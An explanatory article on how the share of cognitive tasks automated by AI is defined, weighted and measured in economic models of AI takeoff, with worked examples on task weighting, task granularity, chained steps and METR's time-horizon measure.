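# What a Percentage of Cognitive Tasks Automated Means, and How It Is Weighted

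## Shares of tasks automated in models of AI takeoff

The share of cognitive tasks automated measures how much of people's mental work machines could take over, or have taken over. Economists and forecasters use it to place an economy between 0%, where people do all such work, and 100%, where machines do all of it or could. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can carry out, such as checking an invoice or drafting a letter, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The share is the total weight of the automated tasks divided by the total weight of all tasks in a chosen set.

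The share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate plays a large part in forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines takeoff as the period from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), considers an earlier period. It starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate 100%. The report's simulations gave a median length of about three years. The meaning of that estimate depends on which tasks are included in the total.

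### Output as the work of many tasks

Forecasters took the practice of measuring automation by tasks from the theory of economic growth. Simpler growth models treat labour and capital (machines, buildings, equipment) as two totals that combine to make output. In a task-based model, output comes from many separate tasks, each done by a person or a machine, and automating a task means moving it from a person to a machine. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled growth driven by inventions that save labour but need more capital, and found that producers adopt such inventions only in countries with high productivity. So inventing a machine and using it were already separate events in this literature in the 1990s.

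Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate Zeira's model in its simplest form:

Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ, where the exponents add up to 1.

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, and each X is the amount of one task that gets done. For a task that nobody has automated, one unit of labour produces one unit of the task. For an automated task, one unit of capital does the same. If the economy spreads its labour L and its capital K over the tasks in the best way, the long formula shrinks (up to a constant) to

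Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

where α is the sum of the exponents of the automated tasks. That α is already a share of tasks automated, and a weighted one, since a task with an exponent of 0.3 counts three times as much as a task with an exponent of 0.1. It is also the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. In this model nobody has to choose between weighting a task by its importance and weighting it by the money it earns, because the two weights are the same number.

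If α rises with automation, capital's share of income should rise too, and so should the long-run growth rate, which in this model is the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). But Aghion and colleagues point out that both were roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

Economists have tried two repairs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, let the list of tasks change. They arrange tasks along a line from N − 1 to N, and capital can do every task up to some point I. Each new, more complex task enters at the top and the simplest task drops off the bottom, so the total stays at 1. If new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated fraction stays constant. Zeira's model is a special case of theirs. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) called the division of tasks between capital and labour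 the task content of production. The other repair, by Aghion and colleagues, changes how tasks combine.

### Complements, ρ and σ

Two tasks are complements when more of one does little good without more of the other. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) illustrates this with farm work, which requires both tilling the soil and planting the seed. A satellite-guided tractor may till ten times as much land as an ox and a plough, but if the farmhands plant no more seed than before, most of the tilled land stays bare.

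The standard formula for this, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, raises the amount of every task to a power ρ, adds the results up, and raises the sum to the power 1/ρ. The number ρ is the substitution parameter. Many authors prefer to work with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which buyers shift their use of one task relative to another when the relative price moves by 1%. At ρ = 1 the tasks are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0, where σ = 1, the formula turns into Zeira's. Below that, with ρ negative and σ less than 1, the tasks are complements. (The published chapter by Aghion and colleagues prints the condition for complements as ρ > 0. This is a slip, which a margin note in an online copy corrects to ρ < 0.)

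Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes σ two-thirds. Suppose a farm has two equally important tasks, tilling and planting. If a tractor multiplies tilling by ten and nothing else changes, the harvest grows by a factor of 2.3. Even if the tractor could till without limit, the harvest would grow by a factor of at most 4. If the people who used to till switch to planting and planting doubles, that ceiling rises to 8. With stronger complements, such as ρ = −1, the two ceilings are 2 and 4.

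Davidson applies the same arithmetic to a whole economy. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so twice as much work goes into each remaining task. Total output doubles if AI's output on its own tasks only keeps pace, and rises eightfold if the supply of AI workers is unlimited. In general, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most (1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ), where the exponent is 3 for Davidson's value of ρ. Counting x differently therefore changes the forecast of output.

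Jones and Tonetti hold σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1 throughout. They call the tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. Davidson describes the evidence for his own value of σ as only weakly relevant.

### Davidson's model

Davidson defines takeoff using shares of tasks because they describe the AI more directly than economic growth does. He considered using growth, for instance the time it takes world output to go from growing at 5% a year to growing at 30%. Anyone can measure that, but growth figures would miss enormously capable AI if bottlenecks delayed its effect on the economy. He admits that starting from 20% of tasks is "fairly arbitrary". A single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already have transformed the economy by 50%. He estimates that AI at the 20% mark would be worth something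 like $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year, roughly half of it pays for labour, and the AI would take over a fifth of that labour.

The engine of the model is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If algorithms improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 is worth ten FLOP from 2020. The model then goes round a loop:

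1. The effective compute in the largest training run so far determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. On Davidson's best guess a run worth 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms gives AI that can do 100% of them, and a run worth 10^32 gives AI that can do 20%. For the shares in between he interpolates, as he explains in a separate post on the main takeaways from his research, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.
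2. AI takes over those tasks and people move to the remaining ones, which raises output. Research on algorithms and on chips also consists of tasks, so research speeds up as well. Davidson assumes that it is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy.
3. Faster research brings better algorithms and cheaper computing, and a richer economy has more to spend on training runs.
4. Algorithms, computing per dollar and dollars spent multiply together to give the effective compute of the next largest run, and the loop begins again.

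The effective FLOP gap between 10^32 and 10^36 is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. Takeoff time is roughly this gap, in orders of magnitude, divided by the average growth rate of effective compute. Davidson chose four after weighing several pieces of weak evidence. The difference in ability between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude, while comparisons of ability with brain size suggested about two. He finds anything from one to eight plausible.

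The model therefore uses the share of tasks to connect computing to the economy, as well as to label its results. The figure of 10^32 depends on a particular definition of 20%. If the definition made 20% easier to reach, the figure would have to be lower and the gap wider. The share also triggers the investment boom that Davidson calls "wake up", when investors and governments grasp what AI is worth and begin to spend accordingly. The report's main text sets this point at AI that can readily automate 6% of tasks, though a footnote gives 3%.

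Davidson doesn't pretend that the share is a firm quantity. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report he concedes four weaknesses:

- It will be hard to measure in practice what percentage of cognitive tasks AI can perform.
- The economy has no fixed set of tasks. New ones keep appearing, and AI will help to create them.
- A percentage leaves open at what cost AI can do the work. AI that can keep a company's books for ten times a bookkeeper's wage is no threat to the bookkeeper. (In his model AI turns out to be far cheaper than people, so the question seldom bites there.)
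- Whether AI can do one task may depend on whether it already does the tasks nearby. A machine will find it easier to answer a customer's letter if it has also handled the earlier correspondence. Davidson leaves this out of the model.

The dependence on nearby tasks is perhaps the most awkward of these for his method. The curve from effective compute to tasks assumes each task has its own threshold at which AI becomes able to do it, but a task that depends on nearby tasks has no such threshold.

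### Four decisions behind any share

Anyone who states a share of tasks automated has chosen, explicitly or implicitly, a set of tasks, a unit (how finely to divide the work into tasks), a weight for each task, and a test that a task must pass to count as automated.

Models with nearly the same mathematics can define the share of tasks automated differently, so a figure of 20% from one is not equivalent to 20% from another. Davidson includes only cognitive tasks, weights them by economic value in 2020, and counts those that AI could readily do. *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, has a similar feedback loop in which effective compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and output feeds back into effective compute. It uses a fixed set of equally weighted labour tasks, does not separate cognitive from manual ones, and adds no new tasks over time. Jones and Tonetti let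 some tasks matter more than others in production, but measure how much of the economy is automated by the unweighted fraction of tasks. They count a task only when firms actually use capital for it.

A small invented economy makes the difference easy to see. It has five tasks, which take 100 hours and cost $4,000 in wages.

| Task | Hours | Wage per hour | Wages paid | Share by count | Share by hours | Share by wages |
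|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Keeping records | 30 | $20 | $600 | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| B. Drafting | 20 | $40 | $800 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C. Analysis | 10 | $80 | $800 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| D. Decisions | 10 | $120 | $1,200 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| E. Attending to clients | 30 | $20 | $600 | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Total | 100 | | $4,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose that AI takes over only task A, keeping records. It has then automated 20% of tasks by count, or one in five. The share is 30% by hours, because keeping records is slow work, and 15% by wages, because the work is also badly paid. Davidson's takeoff begins at 20%. The economy has just reached that milestone by count and is well past it by hours. By wages, the nearest of the three measures to the economic value he uses, takeoff has not yet begun.

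The order in which AI takes over the tasks also matters. If AI had automated decisions (task D) first, the economy would have passed the milestone with tasks weighted by wages (30%) but missed it with tasks weighted by hours (10%). Drafting is the only task that counts for 20% under all three weightings, and that is a coincidence.

However, once AI has automated every task, the share is 100% under all three weights. In this example, the choice of weight can therefore lengthen or shorten takeoff by changing when it starts, while the end date stays the same.

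The remaining decisions also affect the table. If attending to clients does not count as cognitive work, task E drops out of the total, and all three of A's shares rise even though AI can do no more than before. If record-keeping is split into filing and checking, AI has automated two tasks out of six instead of one out of five, while the hours and wages stay the same. If AI could keep the records but the firm still pays a clerk to do it, task A counts as automated if the measure is what AI can do, but not if it is what AI already does.

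The usual list of tasks for a real economy is O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes some 900 occupations by the tasks their workers do. It rates tasks by their importance and frequency within an occupation but doesn't give hours or pay for individual tasks, so anyone who wants a share weighted by hours or wages has to estimate those weights.

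## Which tasks count as cognitive

The meaning of a figure such as "20% of cognitive tasks" depends on which tasks count as cognitive. In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson counts any part of a workflow that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. In his example, a plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan to fix it, and deciding from second to second which movements to make, but not the purely physical labour.

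This definition separates the cognitive and physical parts of each job rather than classifying whole jobs as one or the other. Davidson holds that all tasks have some cognitive component, so practically every worker contributes something to the total. The definition also makes 100% a demanding milestone, since AI at that level could guide a pair of hands through a plumbing repair in real time, even if robotic hands capable of the work did not yet exist.

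### Knowledge work, remote work and cognitive work

Cognitive work is broader than knowledge work and remote work, though the three are easy to confuse. Knowledge work usually means jobs that consist mainly of handling information or applying expertise, such as law or accounting. Remote work, as Matthew Barnett defines it in a study for Epoch AI, is work that people can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Davidson's set of cognitive tasks includes nearly all knowledge work and much of what people do on site.

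| | Knowledge work | Remote work | Cognitive work in Davidson's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | The whole job | Reading scans, planning operations, writing notes | All of that, plus judging the state of the tissue and choosing each cut |
| Lorry driver | None of the job | Planning routes, filling in forms | All of that, plus watching the road and deciding when to steer and brake |
| Teacher | The whole job | Preparing lessons, marking and, if a video call will do, teaching | All of that, plus noticing who is lost and deciding how to keep order |

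The classification of the lorry driver's job changes most from column to column. None of it is knowledge work and little of it is remote, but most of the driving is cognitive on Davidson's definition, because turning a wheel takes little effort compared with knowing when to turn it. This broad reading fits his remark that a few one-off successes, such as automating driving, could reach 5% of cognitive tasks.

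Reasonable definitions can classify the same work differently. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose tasks people can do virtually, and a physical sector. They put surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching in the physical sector because these must be done in person, however much thought they take. A surgeon's decision about where to cut is therefore a cognitive task for Davidson but part of a physical one for Kording and Marinescu.

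The words "in principle" also make Davidson's definition somewhat looser. A surgeon could operate from another city with good enough cameras and a robot arm. The part of the definition about remote work therefore covers more tasks as equipment improves, while the part about the brain does not change.

### Two estimates of remote work

Remote work is easier to measure than cognitive work in Davidson's sense, because surveys already ask people about their working conditions. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used two such surveys from O*NET to draw up fifteen conditions that would rule out working from home. They classified an occupation as one that can't be done from home if it met any one of these conditions, for example if its average worker used email less than once a month or spent most of the day walking or running, or if handling objects or dealing directly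 with the public was very important to the job. They then combined the results with official figures on employment and pay.

Dingel and Neiman concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs paid better than the rest and accounted for about 46% of all wages, assuming every occupation works the same hours.

Dingel and Neiman call their 37% an upper bound because their conditions identify what makes working from home impossible but miss much of what makes it difficult. The method oddly classes childcare workers and couriers as able to work from home, but not travel agents or telephone operators. When Dingel and Neiman rated the occupations by hand, they reversed all four results. Teachers affect the total most. The country has 8.8 million of them, and the method counts 98% as having jobs they could do remotely. That seemed sensible in the spring of 2020, but counting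 none of them would lower the estimate by about six percentage points.

In an Epoch AI study, Barnett classified tasks instead of jobs. He had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or in-person based on its description, then checked a small random sample himself. GPT-4o labeled 34% of tasks as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18%.

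The 34% and 37% figures measure different things, and the closest counterpart to Dingel and Neiman's 37% is Barnett's 13%. Barnett attributes the gap to purpose. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue through a pandemic, when people accepted a video call in place of a visit to the doctor, while he wanted to know which tasks an AI agent with control of a computer might soon take over. Dingel and Neiman also pass a job unless something rules it out, whereas Barnett's stricter count fails an occupation if even one of its five main tasks needs someone on site. Finally, Dingel and Neiman weight occupations by the number of people in them, but Barnett's 13% is a share of occupations.

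Barnett's numbers also suggest how much remote work is done in jobs that mix remote and in-person tasks. If occupations list roughly equal numbers of tasks, the 13% of occupations that pass his test can supply at most 13 of the 34 percentage points. The other 21 or more must come from occupations with at least one in-person task near the top of the list. Counting only fully remote jobs leaves out this work, as well as the thinking that people do on site, which Davidson includes and Barnett does not.

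Barnett estimates that automating all remote work would roughly double US output under pessimistic assumptions and increase it more than tenfold under the optimistic ones he prefers.

### One wage for two kinds of work

Weighting cognitive tasks by their economic value requires deciding how much of a plumber's pay is for thinking. The plumber receives one wage for both thinking and manual work, and there is no obviously right way to divide it. Suppose the plumber earns $40 an hour. If a labourer would do the same repair under instruction for $15 an hour, the thinking seems to be worth the other $25. But if customers would pay only $10 an hour for a plumber to talk them through the repair by video, the thinking seems to be worth $10. The cognitive share of the wage is 63% by the first method and 25% by the second.

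Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, trace the difficulty of separating cognitive from manual work to the "double duty" of the human body, which has both muscles to act with and a brain to direct them. In their model, all output needs both physical action (hardware) and instructions (software). Output is zero if either is missing, so all of it could be credited to either one. They still split US labour for 1968–2019 into manual and cognitive parts to compare the growth of the two factors, and found that software grew faster than hardware.

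Davidson's figure of $10 trillion a year for AI at the 20% mark treats all labour as cognitive, since it is a fifth of everything the world pays for labour. He concedes in a footnote that this is a bit high because many tasks have a physical component, but he also gives two effects that would raise the figure. AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced, since it would be cheaper to run, and it would speed up investment and technological progress. He doesn't estimate the size of the physical component or of these two effects.

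If cognitive work earned 80% of wages, a fifth of it would be worth $8 trillion a year before those effects. If it earned only 46%, the share of US wages that Dingel and Neiman found in jobs people could do from home, a fifth would be worth $4.6 trillion. The difference matters for recognising the start of takeoff from economic data. AI that did $5 trillion of people's work a year would be halfway to the 20% mark by Davidson's conversion, but past it if cognitive work earned 46% of wages.

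Davidson's shortcut can be defended. Growiec and colleagues distinguish mechanisation, in which machines replace human muscle, from automation, in which software replaces human thought, and they consider mechanisation far advanced. A digger's driver, for example, is paid to operate the machine, which does the lifting. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which machines perform all physical actions and people or AI only operate them. All wages in such an economy are pay for cognitive work, so Davidson's conversion needs no correction. But the model fits plumbers and surgeons badly. They need little strength, but they do need their hands, and no machine in common use can yet replace a plumber's hands.

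The five-task example from the previous section has the same problem. Attending to clients earns $600 of the $4,000 in wages. If all of that is cognitive work, automating record-keeping automates 15% of cognitive work, weighted by wages. The share rises to 16% if half of attending to clients is cognitive, and to 18% if none of it is. The range is narrow only because this doubtful task is a small part of the wage bill.

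### One set for all labour

*GATE* avoids the problem by putting all labour into one set of tasks, which differ only in complexity and therefore in how much computing it takes to automate them. It acknowledges that separating manual from cognitive tasks would probably matter a great deal, because AI is progressing more slowly in the physical world. It leaves the distinction out because the model would then need more computing, and because its modellers knew of no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or of how robots would perform them.

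Because of this simplicity, percentages from GATE have a different meaning, with full automation including the plumber's physical work. Suppose that Barnett's 34% held for GATE's equally weighted tasks. AI that could do every remote task and nothing else would then have automated 34% of tasks in GATE, but 100% in a model that counted only remote tasks. Similarly, automating 20% of remote tasks would automate only about 7% of all tasks. Davidson's set lies somewhere between these two, and locating it exactly would require dividing the plumber's work into cognitive and physical tasks. GATE nevertheless takes its concept of an effective FLOP gap from Davidson, who defined it for cognitive tasks alone.

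Other economists leave physical labour out. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists it as a separate input to production but drops it from its future scenarios. This is convenient, but it excludes by assumption the possibility that a shortage of physical labour limits the rest of production.

### Physical tasks as a bottleneck

Kording and Marinescu build their model around that possibility. It has an intelligence sector and a physical sector, each combining workers with its own kind of capital, and the economy needs the output of both. They argue that people affect the world by physical means and that intelligence helps them do it well. In education, AI could write better teaching materials, but someone still has to run the classroom, and after a point better materials add little. Because AI is getting cheaper much faster than physical equipment, it takes over intelligence tasks first and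 workers move into the physical sector.

How tightly the physical sector limits output depends partly on which tasks are classed as physical. If the substitution parameter ρ is −0.5, Davidson's value, and nobody changes jobs, unlimited intelligence can multiply output by at most 4 when physical tasks are half the economy, as in the farm example of the previous section. When they are two-thirds of it, the limit is 2.25. Classing surgery and classroom teaching as physical therefore lowers the limit without any new evidence about AI.

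In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of intelligence tasks and later level off. Both simulations assume that the intelligence and physical sectors are complements, and are weak evidence that they are, because Kording and Marinescu borrowed the elasticity between the sectors from estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing and chose several other values for illustration.

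Barnett doubts that in-person work would be much of a bottleneck. US output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, although about a third of workers had moved to working from home. He infers from this that remote work substitutes easily for in-person work, with an elasticity well above 1. But he also offers another explanation, that many of these tasks could always have been done remotely and people did them in person for a small gain in productivity. This explanation seems better, because a teacher who gives a lesson by video is doing the same task from a different place. That is little evidence that any amount of remote work could replace tasks that must be done in person, such as fixing a pipe.

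Robots could loosen the bottleneck, and they would affect different people than generative AI does. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) rates 774 occupations by how closely the abilities they need match what robots can do. The ratings, which are not shares of tasks automated, are highest in physically demanding jobs with lower pay, while exposure to generative AI is highest in cognitive and creative work. Leaving out everything to do with manipulating objects changes the ranking substantially, which is consistent with the idea that manual work is a large part of what remains to be automated.

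Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, asks how long the bottleneck might last. Moravec's paradox is that perception and movement, which people find effortless, can take far more computing than logic or mathematics. Bara imagines an economy with one cognitive and one physical task, equally important, in which an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. If computing capacity grows by about 22% a year, AI takes over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. Between those two points, workers receive half of all income.

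The length of that wait depends mostly on the assumptions. The computing requirements Bara cites imply a gap of between a hundredfold and ten-millionfold, and he uses the top of the range. A hundredfold gap would shorten the wait from 81 years to 23.

Bara also defines cognitive tasks more narrowly than Davidson. He attributes the cost of physical tasks to visual processing, simulation and the control of movement. Davidson counts seeing the leak and deciding each movement as cognitive, so his 100% includes much of what makes Bara's physical task expensive. In Bara's example economy, AI could therefore fully automate the cognitive task in year 12 and still be decades short of 100% by Davidson's definition.

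## Where one task ends and another begins

Bara's economy has two tasks, the invented one from the first section has five, and O*NET lists nearly 19,000. The same work could be divided into any of these numbers of tasks, because nothing in a working day marks where one task stops and the next starts. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do may therefore report different shares if one divides the work more finely.

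### O*NET's levels and finer lists

O*NET describes work at several levels. It lists about twenty task statements for each occupation. It also has a hierarchy of activities that recur across occupations: 41 broad ones (such as getting information), more than 300 intermediate ones and about 2,000 detailed ones.

The task statements vary a lot in size. One of them, "diagnose and repair heating systems", combines reasoning with manual work. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026), a working paper from George Washington University, divides such statements by pairing each task with the detailed activities that O*NET links to it. The method splits the heating task into a diagnosis, which the paper rates as purely digital, and a repair, which must be done by hand. Across 923 occupations, this turns 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units.

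That is only 27% more units, so at least 73% of the tasks must have stayed whole. The division isn't always clean. A chiropractor's task of diagnosing health problems splits into gathering information from medical histories, examining the patient and making the diagnosis. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate the chiropractor's diagnosis as needing physical handling, like the examination, but rate the heating engineer's diagnosis as digital.

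Dividing tasks more finely can make the list shorter. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) broke 20,950 O*NET tasks (a different count from Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's) into 15,989 "atomic activities", each a verb with an object, such as "select method". There are fewer activities than tasks because the same activity turns up in many tasks. Cai and colleagues then arranged the activities in a family tree with a median depth of nine levels.

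A share depends on which level of such a tree it uses. One branch, a group of activities that create information, contains 222 atomic activities. Cai and colleagues found AI software for 99 of them. Someone who treated the branch as a single activity could say that people use AI for it, while someone who counted its members would get 45%. (And software that helps with an activity need not do all of it.)

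### Split tasks and mixed tasks

In the five-task example, splitting record-keeping (task A) in two raised the share by count from one task in five to two in six. If an analyst splits it in three (entering records, checking them and filing them), AI that can keep records has automated three tasks out of seven, or 43%. If the analyst instead splits decisions (task D) in three and leaves record-keeping whole, the share falls from one task in five to one in seven, or 14%.

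Weighting by wages or hours removes this problem, because the share stays at 15% by wages and 30% by hours however many tasks the analyst divides the work into.

Wage weights don't help with a task that AI can do only in part. Suppose that half of analysis (task C) is gathering data, which AI can do, and half is judgement, which it can't. Analysis earns 20% of all wages. What it adds to the automated share depends on the rule for counting mixed tasks:

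| A mixed task counts | Points added by C | Share by wages with A also automated |
|---|---|---|
| Only if AI can do all of it | 0 | 15% |
| For the part AI can do | 10 | 25% |
| In full, if AI can do at least half of it | 20 | 35% |

If Davidson's takeoff starts at 20%, it hasn't begun under the top row's rule but is well under way under the other two. In the middle row, an hour of gathering data also counts as much as an hour of judgement. If the firm could hire someone to gather the data for $30 an hour instead of the analyst's $80, those five hours would be worth $150, and C would add about 4 points instead of 10.

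Published estimates use similar rules. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ask what it would take for AI to cut the time a worker spends on a task by at least half, which is close to the rule in the bottom row. Barnett used something like the rule in the top row to find that the five main tasks were all remote in 13% of occupations.

### 47% of jobs or 9%

The best-known dispute about the unit of analysis concerns whole jobs. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne asked how many US jobs computers could take over. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on nine O*NET ratings of those occupations, for qualities such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the model to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability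 above 70% accounted for about 47% of US employment.

This method gives everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. They related Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the tasks that workers reported in an OECD survey, and calculated a new probability for each worker. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability, but only 24% of the clerks in the survey could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. With the same 70% cut-off, the share of US jobs at high risk dropped to about 9%.

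Both estimates go back to the same 70 labels, so the two teams weren't disagreeing about what machines can do. Much of the difference comes from the cut-off. A clerk whose probability falls from 75% to 65% stops counting as a job at risk, much as task C adds 20 points under the most generous rule in the table and nothing under the strictest. So 9% is a better estimate than 47% of how many jobs consist almost entirely of automatable work, but neither is a share of tasks. Most of the work in a country could be automatable even if few jobs passed the cut-off.

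### Atomistic tasks

One way to deal with mixed tasks is to keep dividing them until none are mixed. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume this is possible. They suppose that all human work consists of unchanging "atomistic" tasks, each a well-defined piece of computation and much smaller than any task in O*NET.

Their example is an economist's task of teaching economic theory, which is a single statement in O*NET. They divide it into smaller tasks such as planning the course, recalling the theories, preparing slides, formulating lectures, producing speech, understanding students' questions, setting and grading problems, and perhaps reading students' facial expressions.

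Korinek and Suh then order these tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. An automation index, I, marks the most complex task that machines can do at a given time. The share of tasks automated, Φ(I), is the total weight of the tasks below that mark. As the index rises, each task in turn goes from not automated to fully automated, so no rule for mixed tasks is necessary. Whether all tasks are eventually automated also depends on the model's assumptions about Φ. If task complexity has an upper limit, the share reaches 100% in finite time as the index grows, but if it has none, some tasks always remain.

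This definition of the share is clean, but nobody has a list of atomistic tasks or knows the shape of Φ. Korinek and Suh choose several shapes to illustrate different futures. A forecaster who wants real data has to use O*NET's tasks, most of which are mixtures of atomistic tasks.

In the teaching example, Korinek and Suh mention that the economist does all these things while keeping track of the plan. Keeping track is work too, and it gets easier to overlook as the tasks get smaller. If the list leaves it out, AI could do every task listed and still not be able to teach the course. But it would be a strange task to list separately, because it consists of coordinating the others.

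### Chains of steps

Small errors also compound when AI does many tasks in a row. Suppose a job has twenty steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If its failures are independent and nobody catches them, it gets all twenty right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time to complete the whole job correctly 95% of the time. If a task counts as automated when AI gets it right at least 95% of the time, this job is fully automated when counted as twenty tasks but not automated when counted as one.

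In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build a model based on where people check AI's output for errors. They use "step" for what most economists call a task, and a firm must complete every step in sequence to produce anything. A person can do a step by hand or augment it, which means having AI do it and then checking the result. A step is automated only if AI's output goes straight into another AI step without a person checking it. They call a run of steps connected this way a chain, and a person checks it once, at the end.

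They illustrate this with a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI takes over the middle three steps, and the data scientist checks only the report. Two of the five steps, or 40%, are then automated, and drafting the report is augmented. If checked work counted as automated, the share would be 60%. The data scientist now has three tasks instead of five: defining the question, getting a good report out of the AI, and presenting it. An analyst who listed the job's tasks after this change might not include finding data.

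AI may take over a step that a person could do faster if it were a separate task, because checking happens only once per chain of steps. Suppose checking a report takes 30 minutes, AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and a failed report means starting again. If AI does the analysis and the report, both steps succeed 81% of the time and the data scientist spends about 37 minutes checking on average. If AI also finds the data, the success rate falls to 73% and the average rises to 41 minutes. Finding the data by hand might take 10 minutes, while checking data that AI had found might take 15, or nearly 17 on average after failures. As a separate task, finding the data would therefore be faster by hand. Within the chain, giving that step to AI adds only about 4 minutes of checking, which is less than the 10 minutes it would take by hand.

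In this model, whether a task is automated depends on the tasks next to it, so tasks can't be classified one at a time. Davidson's model leaves out this dependence, but Demirer and colleagues offer some evidence that it matters. They combined O*NET tasks with human ratings of what AI could help with, data from the AI company Anthropic on what people use AI for, and a GPT-generated ordering of each occupation's tasks. The steps that AI carried out tended to be consecutive. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did less of the work where those steps were scattered. AI was also more likely to carry out a given kind of step in occupations where it did the neighbouring ones.

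Similar tasks could easily be next to each other, which alone would explain the clustering. Comparing similar steps across occupations gives better evidence, because it holds the kind of work roughly constant. But O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do tasks, so all three results depend on an order that a language model supplied.

Chains also make automation uneven over time. Improvements in AI may change nothing within a firm until it becomes worth handing over a longer chain, and then several steps are automated at once. Across an economy these jumps may average out, since firms organise their work differently. Within a firm, the elasticity of substitution between steps is effectively zero because each step is indispensable, but Demirer and colleagues show that the combined output of many such firms can follow the CES formula from the first section, with more room for substitution.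 A value of ρ measured for whole industries may therefore be wrong for small steps.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a related conclusion in *O-Ring Automation*. The title refers to Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an O-ring model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, so one bad task spoils the product. Gans and Goldfarb add that when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

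A simple example shows how this affects the share of tasks automated. A worker spends one hour on each of five tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the five qualities, so it starts at 1. A machine can do any of the tasks as well as the worker does in an hour. If the firm automates one task, the worker can spend 1.25 hours on each of the other four, and output rises to 1.25⁴, or 2.4. Output is 4.6 with two tasks automated and 6.25 with three. With four it falls to 5, because by then the worker has enough time to do the fourth task better than the machine. The firm therefore stops at three tasks, or 60% by count. The machine would have to be more than 25% better for the firm to automate the fourth task, and more than five times as good for it to automate the fifth (leaving aside the wage saved). A task-by-task comparison would miss this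 limit, because the machine matches the worker's original performance on every task.

### Ordering tasks by how long they take people

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress without dividing up whole jobs. It puts tasks in order of how long they take people and looks for the length at which AI starts to fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Others take a working day or more, such as making a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, had AI systems attempt them all, and fitted a curve for each system:

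p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, regardless of how long the system takes, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

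Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. If longer tasks were harder only because they gave AI more chances to slip, as in the twenty-step example, the 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter, so something besides length must also matter.

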